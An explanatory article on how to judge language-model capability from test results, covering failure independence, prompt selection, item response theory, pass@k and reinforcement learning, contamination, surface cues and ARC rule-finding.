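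In a later collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) described his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", having left out about ten right answers to variations of one story. In the best-known kind of example, he asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months. When he asked whether a dead cow called Bess would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 correctly answered no. The first question presupposes that the cow will come back to life, and a program that continues text is likely to continue from that assumption.

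Retesting only a model's past failures creates a different bias. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and gave them to the 2022 version. Four answers were right, one was questionable and one was wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that a test like this can detect improvement but not deterioration. It can also show improvement when the model hasn't changed. If a model answers each question correctly half the time at random, it will get about half of its past failures right on a second try.

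Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set of 80 examples, not counting duplicates. GPT-3 succeeded on 50% of them, up from 45% in 2020, but a difference of five points on 80 questions could easily be chance. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus did find the newer version much less likely to give absurd answers or wander off the subject, but this improvement hardly affected the scores because their marking scheme was strict.

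Published failures can also stop being useful tests. The 2022 statistics blog post *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* reports retrying a question about supposed links between Donald Trump's tweets and various economic figures. GPT-3 had earlier given different nonsense each time, but now it gave the same sensible answer every time. OpenAI may have corrected the answers, as the title suggests, or the model may have improved generally. If a company does train a model on a published failure, the guess rate for that question rises towards 1, and a right answer is no longer much evidence about how the model would do on other questions.

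### When failures share a cause

When a model fails repeatedly, we can multiply the ratios only if the failures are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the capacity, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. With a guess rate of 0.01 and a slip rate of 0.6, one wrong answer counts 1.65 to 1 against capacity, so ten independent wrong answers would count 1.65 to the power of 10, or about 150 to 1.

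Failures often aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the prompt is hopeless, meaning that even a model with the capacity always fails with it, and that otherwise such a model fails 20% of the time. The slip rate on one question is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, as before. But the probability that the model fails ten times in a row is slightly over 0.5, because that happens whenever the prompt is hopeless. A model without the capacity fails ten times with probability 0.99 to the power of 10, or 0.90. The ten failures together therefore count 0.90/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, against capacity, which is only slightly more than the 1.65 to 1 from the first failure alone.

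The extreme case is temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that a prompt that gets a wrong answer at this setting will get the same wrong answer every time, even if random sampling would usually have found the right one. Repeating such a prompt a hundred times therefore gives no more evidence than running it once. The 157 tests include milder cases of this repetition. Marcus and Davis accidentally left out the word "juice" after "cranberry" in one version of the story, then corrected it and ran it again, and both versions count as failures.

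Several questions in one prompt can also fail for the same reason. Davis explained unary notation to GPT-3, in which five is 11111, and then asked it for two sums and two products. All four answers were wrong and had too many ones. A single token can contain several ones, so GPT-3 may have miscounted them in every problem. If so, it misread the numbers, and its errors don't show whether it could add them. Earlier answers can also influence later ones. nostalgebraist describes a model that makes one stray mistake on a maths test and then repeats it throughout, because a student who made that mistake once would probably make it again.

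To get independent evidence, an evaluator has to change whatever might be causing the failures. Ten differently worded prompts are better than ten runs of one prompt, and ten prompts in different formats are better still if the format confuses the model. If the model keeps failing as the evaluator removes these causes, the ratio begins to climb towards 150 to 1. Successes can also share a cause, as GPT-3's hospital endings did, so it is the same mistake to multiply their ratios as if they were independent.

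### When the prompt gives the answer away

Gwern asks whether any prompt works, which encourages an evaluator to search for one. But the evaluator usually knows the right answer and can reveal part of it in the prompt.

A prompt may openly supply part of the reasoning being tested. The revised juice prompt identified the danger of mixing things as the issue, stated that some mixtures are perfectly fine, and offered two sentences as possible answers. GPT-3 still had to choose between them, but the prompt had already largely identified the relevant question. This would not matter in a test of whether GPT-3 could classify mixtures, but Marcus and Davis wanted to know whether it would work out for itself that the drink was safe.

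A prompt can also give the answer away without containing a hint, if the evaluator chose it because it produced the right answer. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random, and an evaluator tries up to eight wordings of the same question, stopping when the model is right. The probability that the model is right at least once is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 0.90. The model only guessed, and the evaluator recognized the right answer. nostalgebraist makes a related point, that prompts a person has refined by hand test the person and the machine together.

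The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure success on another. A prompt that worked by luck on the first set will fall to the guess rate on the second. The Word in Context result is much better evidence for Gwern's view than the Hawking transcript, if whoever found the prompt did not tune it on the same questions. A correct answer to one of its two-way questions is weak evidence, but a score above 70% on the whole benchmark is hard to get by luck.

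This also narrows the gap between the two sides. nostalgebraist accepts that if some prompt works on every variation of a task, the model must know how to do it. Gwern's question has a useful answer if "works" means that the prompt succeeds on questions other than those used to find it. Marcus and Davis's complaint that nobody knows in advance which wording will work then applies to the search for a prompt but not to the result. How to describe a model that needs the right wording remains in dispute, and nostalgebraist's doubt that such a model has a stable set of skills is still somewhat persuasive.

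### Estimating guess and slip rates from many questions

The guess and slip rates above are assumptions. People who design exams have long had to estimate such rates from data, and their main tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a test-taker's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. A version with both rates is:

P(right) = g + (1 − g − s) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

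Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If θ is far below b, the probability of a right answer is close to g. If θ is far above b, the probability is close to 1 − s. With g = 0.25 and s = 0.1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty is right 57.5% of the time. Simpler versions set s to zero, or both g and s to zero.

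The statistical procedure estimates the test-takers' abilities and the properties of the questions together, so nobody has to know beforehand which test-takers have the ability. If language models that fail nearly every other question of a kind get one question right a quarter of the time, that question's guess rate is probably about 0.25. If models that succeed at nearly everything else miss it one time in ten, its slip rate is probably about 0.1. The procedure needs results from many models on many questions, and it can go wrong if the models share a bad habit, which may then look like a property of the question.

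A single θ is too crude for questions that need several abilities. *Beyond Scores* (2026) applies a multidimensional form of item response theory to 41 language models and three mathematics benchmarks. A table called a Q-matrix lists which of 35 fine-grained abilities each question requires. The method then estimates a profile for each model, with one value per ability. One way to check a profile is to test whether it predicts the model's results on questions that weren't used to estimate it.

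Cognitive diagnosis models, which also come from educational testing, estimate which skills a test-taker has. The simplest ones give each question a guess rate for test-takers who lack at least one required skill and a slip rate for those who have them all, which extends the calculation in the table above to many questions. *SkillEval* (2026) uses a neural-network version in which only the skills assigned to a question affect the prediction for it. This makes its predictions for individual questions less accurate than those of another method, IRTNet, which uses all of its dimensions for every question. However, *SkillEval* ranks language models more accurately on every benchmark in the comparison, and its profiles change less when the method is retrained. It is therefore better suited to choosing between models than to predicting whether a model will get one particular question right.

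Differences between questions can also help locate the cause of a failure. Suppose a program has to walk a simulated animal to a piece of food, and it fails when the food rolls behind a wall. It may be unable to steer around the wall, or it may treat hidden food as if it no longer existed. If it walks around the same wall to food that stays in view, steering is probably not the problem. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden et al., 2023) turns this kind of argument into a statistical method. The evaluator specifies what each task demands and how the system's chance of success depends on those demands and on its capabilities. Bayes' rule then updates the estimates of several capabilities at once, using the whole pattern of results, which an average over all the tasks would hide.

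The same approach would have improved the juice tests. An evaluator could ask GPT-3 directly whether grape juice is poisonous, then give it the story without the cold and the absentminded mistake, and then give it the full story. If GPT-3 failed only on the full story, those details probably misled it. If it also failed the direct question, missing knowledge would be the better explanation.

A more recent version, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), rates every test item's demand on each capability from 0 to 5, and keeps the 16 capabilities that passed a reliability check. It then infers a system's level on each from its passes and failures. The basic quantity is the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the system's capability to the item's demand. A system with capability 4 facing a demand of 1 has a margin of 1.39,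 and one with capability 2 facing a demand of 4 has a margin of −0.69.

If one item makes both demands on the same system, the prediction depends on how they combine. If a strength can make up for a weakness, a simple rule would average the two margins, giving 0.35, so success is more likely. A failure would then suggest that the system's capabilities fell short overall. If the weakest capability is a bottleneck, the prediction depends on the lower margin, −0.69, so failure is more likely. A failure would then show only that at least one capability probably fell short, and the evaluator would need other items to find out which.

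All of these methods depend on someone having listed the right demands. They also assume that a capability stays roughly constant from one question to the next, which nostalgebraist doubted about GPT-3. And they can't always distinguish a slip from a lack of ability. If a scoring program misreads a tenth of the answers from every model, the estimated slip rates can account for the error, because each question has a slip rate that all the models share. If it misreads the answers of only one model, the procedure will underestimate that model's ability.

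## Does solving a problem once in many attempts count?

A model that usually fails a problem will sometimes solve it if asked many times. Researchers disagree about whether such rare successes show a capacity to reason. Their answer also affects whether they think reinforcement learning gives a model new capacity or makes its existing capacity more reliable.

### How pass@k works

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, pass@k, is therefore:

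pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 63% in 100 attempts and about 92% in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). The second figure is the model's pass@256 on that problem. A benchmark's pass@k is the average pass@k over its problems.

Evaluators don't know p, so they generate n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then estimate:

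pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. If 2 out of 10 answers are right, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. When k equals n, there is only one way to choose the answers, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts then has a 28% chance of looking unsolvable after 128 attempts.

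Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mark the boundary of a model's reasoning capacity by whether it solves a problem at least once in many attempts (pass@k at large k). They argue that accuracy on a single attempt reflects average behaviour, so it misses hard problems that the model can solve but usually doesn't. Even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer, so they limit k to numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

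### Base models overtake their trained versions

A base model has learned only to predict text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. This method produced much of the mathematical skill of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Many researchers hoped it would also teach models new ways to reason, as reinforcement learning had led to new strategies in the game of Go.

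Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after such training. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the network's internal numbers), plus Llama-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME24, which has 30 problems from a difficult American competition. The largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without solved examples. They also ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, but the starting models for those had already been trained to follow instructions.

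The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. A separate experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
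| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues inferred that training had sharpened existing capacity and added nothing fundamentally new. Results on individual problems mostly support this inference. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. For two AIME24 problems, Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found them similar to solutions the base model already tended to write.

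Pass@k can also show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. When a model of the same size learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation, its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's.

One plausible reason reinforcement learning alone would struggle to do this is that a widely used training algorithm scores each solution against the average of its group, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) explains. If every solution in the group fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight and a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 92% of groups contain no right answer.

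Yue and colleagues' results are less uniform than their summary, in which base models consistently score higher at large k. In their comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on the MATH500 benchmark at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the 821 competition problems, three of the six beat the base model by less than a percentage point. These results suggest that training barely changes which problems a model can solve in 256 attempts. The evidence that training shrinks this set of problems comes mainly from longer training, as in the table above, and from other benchmarks.

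### Reasoning or lucky guesses?

Given hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers on the hardest problems, which the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with at least one sound chain of thought for 23.

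For AIME24, they first removed problems that looked guessable. They asked a base model many times for the answer without any reasoning, and dropped the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven hard problems from this set. One was too ambiguous to judge, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution, compared with four of six for the trained model. Programming needed no such check, since a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

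Checking solutions by hand is error-prone, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, given how many own each item, how many own exactly two and how many own exactly three. Yue and colleagues print a base model's answer as an example of a correct chain of thought. After two failed tries, the model sets up the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the model reaches the right answer, 73. It clearly wasn't guessing blindly, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

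In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue that guessing can make pass@k useless at large k. They tested an instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B on computer-generated probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model reached 100% at 8,192 attempts, but a program that picked one of the 30 values at random would solve about 99% of the problems within 128 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, so these figures don't predict their scores, but they show why AIME24 results at k = 1,024 depend so heavily on a hand check of about a dozen solved problems.

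Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ (tau) per attempt. Their example has two models. Model A has a 50% chance on every problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both score 50% on one attempt, but otherwise they look very different:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
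|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

At k = 1, every threshold has equal weight. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model has any noticeable chance of success.

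The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. On a harder version of the probability problems, the starting model beat its trained versions at large k and at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage had dropped sharply by the 2.5% threshold. Averaged over five kinds of problem, the starting model reached a success rate of at least 20% on 14.9% of problems and at least 80% on 1.1%. For the best trained version, these figures were 33.6% and 23.3%.

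This is a good reason not to say that base models reason better than their trained versions. It doesn't refute the claim that training only sharpens what the base model can already do, because sharpening would also make the model more reliable. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 90%, Cover@0.2 counts the problem as newly solved, even though the base model already solved it occasionally.

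### When training does expand what a model can solve

It is easier to tell whether reinforcement learning adds anything new when we know what the model had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled this by training small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on artificial arithmetic problems. During pre-training, the models saw problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. Different copies then went through reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if the intermediate steps were also right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

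On problems of the familiar lengths, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The base model could occasionally solve these, so some attempts earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues call this range the "edge of competence", and they think it explains the conflicting results. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble material that base models have already seen often, so reinforcement learning has little to add.

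Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on six kinds of task. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another field. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables only when trained on that kind of task. Given many attempts (large k), both trained models solved Zebra puzzles that their base models did not. In these puzzles, the solver combines clues to work out who lives where and owns what. Elsewhere, the pattern varied with the task, model size and sampling settings.

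Changing the training method may also help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each training problem 256 times to find those that a model solved rarely or never. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points with this method and fell by an average of 0.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 by 24.4 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH500 by 18.2.

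In 538 cases, counting each model separately, a base model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved the problem in 226 of those cases, but they failed 38 problems that their base models had solved. A teacher supplied some of the solutions, so this result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. It is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

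The base scores also look suspiciously low. Two of the starting models solved 10.0% and 12.2% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per problem, while guessing random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would solve about 23% on average. Something other than weak reasoning may have lowered their scores, such as answers that were cut off or that the marking program couldn't read. If so, part of the gain may come from fixing that.

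Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the trained model pulls ahead as k grows, the reverse of the usual pattern. An agent is a model that acts in rounds, for example by searching, reading the result and then searching again. Zhai and colleagues define pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds. T matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating a single search many times won't substitute for a second one.

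Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 search questions, then compared with the original model on 100 new questions that needed two linked searches, with up to five rounds per attempt. With one attempt per question, the trained agent solved 33.5% and the original 36.3%. The trained agent overtook the original at about four attempts, and at 64 it had solved 81 questions to the original's 77. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, both solved 84. A third version, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions, solved 73 of the two-search questions.

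Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning gave the agent new capabilities, but their evidence comes from very few questions. The trained agent solved five that the original missed and missed one that the original solved. If either agent had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those six, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times in a row is also compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so the original agent might have solved some of the five with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain that training "reweights" strategies the original already had, which sounds a lot like sharpening.

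Researchers still treat the narrowing that Yue and colleagues described as a problem to solve. In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that solutions sampled during training often converge on a few lines of reasoning, so they insert steering words to push the model towards other approaches. Where model sizes are published, the experiments described here used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

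### How high should the bar be?

Part of the dispute is about what "capacity" means. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines it by a model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt. The model lacks the capability if that chance is below about 0.023, has it if the chance is at least 0.125, and is transitional in between. The lower threshold is roughly the highest success rate compatible with 128 straight failures, at 95% confidence. The upper threshold is the rate at which eight attempts produce one success on average, though all eight would still fail about a third of the time.

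Suppose a problem has five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, far below the lower threshold. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or about 0.17, which is above the upper one. By this definition, the model has gained a capability, though it has only become better at steps it could already do. But with 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would have had about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it already had the capacity. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether training added a capacity even when they accept the same probabilities.

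*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* also tests this idea by training models only on single-step problems in four invented symbol systems, then giving them problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a base model had failed 128 times, 22.6% crossed the upper threshold, with an average success rate of 0.60. A rise from almost nothing to 0.60 is a large practical change, whether or not it counts as a new skill. The same training made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single steps they had mastered.

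No single threshold suits every test, because the threshold has to be well above the guess rate, which depends on the number of possible answers. A random guesser on a four-option question would succeed 25% of the time and pass the 0.125 threshold. With 30 possible answers, it would succeed 3.3% of the time, which is still too often to count as incapable under the lower threshold. The thresholds work better for the invented symbol systems, one of which has 17,576 possible answers. For a program that must pass thorough tests, the guess rate is close to zero, so even one success in 256 attempts is strong evidence that the model can produce a solution.

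Cost matters when judging what someone could do with the model. At a success rate of 1%, a user needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt costs ten cents, the total is $30, which may be a bargain for a useful proof. If each attempt is a long agent run costing $20, the total is $6,000. Some attempts, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be repeated at any price.

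The user also has to recognise the right answer. An evaluator can use an answer key to find one success among 256 attempts, but a user without a key needs another way to pick it out. Taking the most common answer won't help if the right one appears 1% of the time and a wrong one appears 30% of the time. Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. If it accepts every right answer and only 2% of wrong ones, then over 256 attempts at a 1% success rate it will accept, on average, between two and three right answers and about five wrong ones.

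## When does a right answer come from something other than reasoning?

Grading only the final answer doesn't show how a model reached it, whether the model gets one attempt or 256. The model may have seen the answer in training, followed a surface cue, produced a likely string, or found a way around the task. To distinguish any of these from reasoning, an evaluator needs to change the question so that reasoning and the alternative would produce different answers.

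A simple case is the shortcut in Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems of answering "yes" whenever the first person named is in front of anybody. Suppose the line, from front to back, is Amy, Bob, Cal, Dee and Eve, and the evaluator asks whether Dee is in front of Bob, neither of whom is at an end. The shortcut gives "yes" because Dee is in front of Eve, but the correct answer is "no".

### Answers from the training data

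Evaluators can test for recall by asking a model questions that were not in its training data. But developers rarely publish that data, so evaluators often have to look for indirect signs.

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 which of two things, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. It answered correctly for 97% of the pairs in a standard set. They then gave it part of a row from the published data file and asked for the rest. It filled in about 61% of the missing cells correctly. GPT-4 had evidently seen the file, but that doesn't prove it used the file to answer. Models also did well on data published after their training ended, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

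Another approach is to test the model on new questions of the same kind. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) cites SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but 26% of the newly generated ones. If the two sets were equally hard, more than half of the first score depended on something that didn't carry over to the new questions.

Some models pass this kind of test. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, then tested it on games that included them. It still chose a legal move 99.98% of the time, which it could not have done by looking up moves in a stored list of games. The best result after full training was 99.99%.

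In a second experiment, a model saw 60 examples that matched numerical colour codes to colour names, then had to name new colours. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. Remembering the usual names would no longer help, but the model still scored 36%. When the researchers shuffled the names at random, which destroyed those relations, it scored 13%.

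*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules. For example, 25 + 38 is 63 in ordinary arithmetic but 64 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 was almost perfect at ordinary two-digit addition and much worse in base 9. Its accuracy also fell on altered versions of other tasks, though it often stayed above chance. A lower score doesn't by itself show that the model was reciting, because most people would also do worse in base 9. The specific wrong answer is more informative, since a model that answers 63 probably added in base 10, while one that answers 54 probably added in base 9 but didn't carry.

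### Changed numbers in school problems

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 50 versions of the 100-question test. The steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same, so a model that reasons should do about equally well on every version, while one that remembers the published problems should do best on the originals.

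Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 scored higher on the original questions than on the typical new version. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers suggested that some models had trained on the test questions. They also hypothesized that current models can't reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data.

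*Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Ivanova et al., 2025) objected that ordinary statistical variation could account for much of this spread. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Over 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart, which is more than the gaps for Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini. The spread does show that a model can solve a problem with one set of numbers and miss it with another, but a model that reasons and makes mistakes a fifth of the time would do the same.

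The lower scores on the new versions are harder to dismiss. Fodor puts the drops at 1 to 9 points, and with a standard deviation of 4, most drops of that size could be chance for any single model. If each of the 25 models were equally likely to do better on either set, 21 or more would score higher on the originals only about once in 2,000 times. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals, and if those happened to be slightly easier, most models would score lower on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range to limit this problem. Contamination remains a plausible explanation for some models, but for others, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models can't reason.

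### Surface cues

A model that relies on a cue can give right answers to questions it has never seen, so testing it on new questions of the same kind won't show that it does. The evaluator has to find questions for which the cue suggests a wrong answer.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models rely on shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But the same assumption would lead it to say, wrongly, that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge."

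They suspected this shortcut because 2,158 examples in MNLI, a standard training set for the task, supported it and only 261 contradicted it. They wrote templates for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, then used them to generate 30,000 test questions. The shortcuts would give the right answer to half of these questions. They then tested four models trained on MNLI, the strongest of which was BERT.

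All four models had scored well on MNLI's own test. On the new questions, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were consistently following a rule, but their overall score would have been close to 50%, so an evaluator who looked only at that score might have concluded that they were guessing. BERT was a partial exception. It got 39% right when the first sentence joined two people with "and", but 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object.

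Adding similar examples to the training data reduced these errors, so the models failed partly because training on MNLI did little to favor a better method. The failures therefore don't show that such models could never learn the task.

*GSM-Symbolic* includes a similar test for mathematics. Suppose Ann picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are small. She has 70 apples, but a model that has learned to use every number in a problem might subtract the five and answer 65. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses like this, accuracy fell by up to 65%, and giving the models worked examples with similar distractions didn't fix the problem. The drop for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was 17 points, according to Fodor. This is stronger evidence than the results from changing the numbers, because the drops are too large to be chance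 and the shortcut of using every number would produce a specific wrong answer. Still, some people would also wonder whether the size of the apples matters.

### Likely strings

A language model learns by predicting text, so it may favour an answer because that answer is common in writing. Researchers can test for this by keeping the procedure for solving the task the same and varying how likely the correct answer is to appear in text.

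*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher. To decode a message, the model has to move every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The steps are the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

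GPT-4 was using the letters to some extent, because a model that guessed a plausible sentence without decoding anything would hardly ever match the right one. The gap suggests that it combined partial decoding with a guess about what people usually write. People do something similar when they read bad handwriting, and it usually helps. A follow-up in 2024 found that o1 did better overall but was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text.

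### Right grids from unintended rules

Newer models have scored very high on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to resist memorization. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. These scores raised the question of whether models find the rules the designers intended.

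*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) tried an early version of this check on the program that placed second in an ARC competition. The paper took puzzles the program had solved, such as one about moving objects to a boundary, and tested it on new puzzles built on the same idea. ConceptARC, a later benchmark, applies this approach to 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each.

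Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models for both the new grid and the rule behind it. With the grids written as numbers and Python available, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, while people who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73%. The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. This is how they classified the rules behind the correct grids:

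| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure rises to about 9% if we leave out the rules that nobody could classify, but the gap is still large.

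Some of the unintended rules relied on coincidences in the grids. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on every grid for that puzzle, but it would fail if the bottom shape filled a larger share of its rectangle than another shape did. Other rules used the numbers that stood for colours, such as one that treated the colour with the highest number as special.

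An "unintended" solution can still come from reasoning, though. For a puzzle about what lies inside a shape, Gemini checked which cells touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Most people wouldn't put it that way, but being connected to the edge is a sensible way to define "outside". Some of the 27% is therefore reasoning that the designers hadn't expected, and the figure overstates how often o3 used an accidental cue. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people saw colours and might have used the code numbers too if they had been given them.

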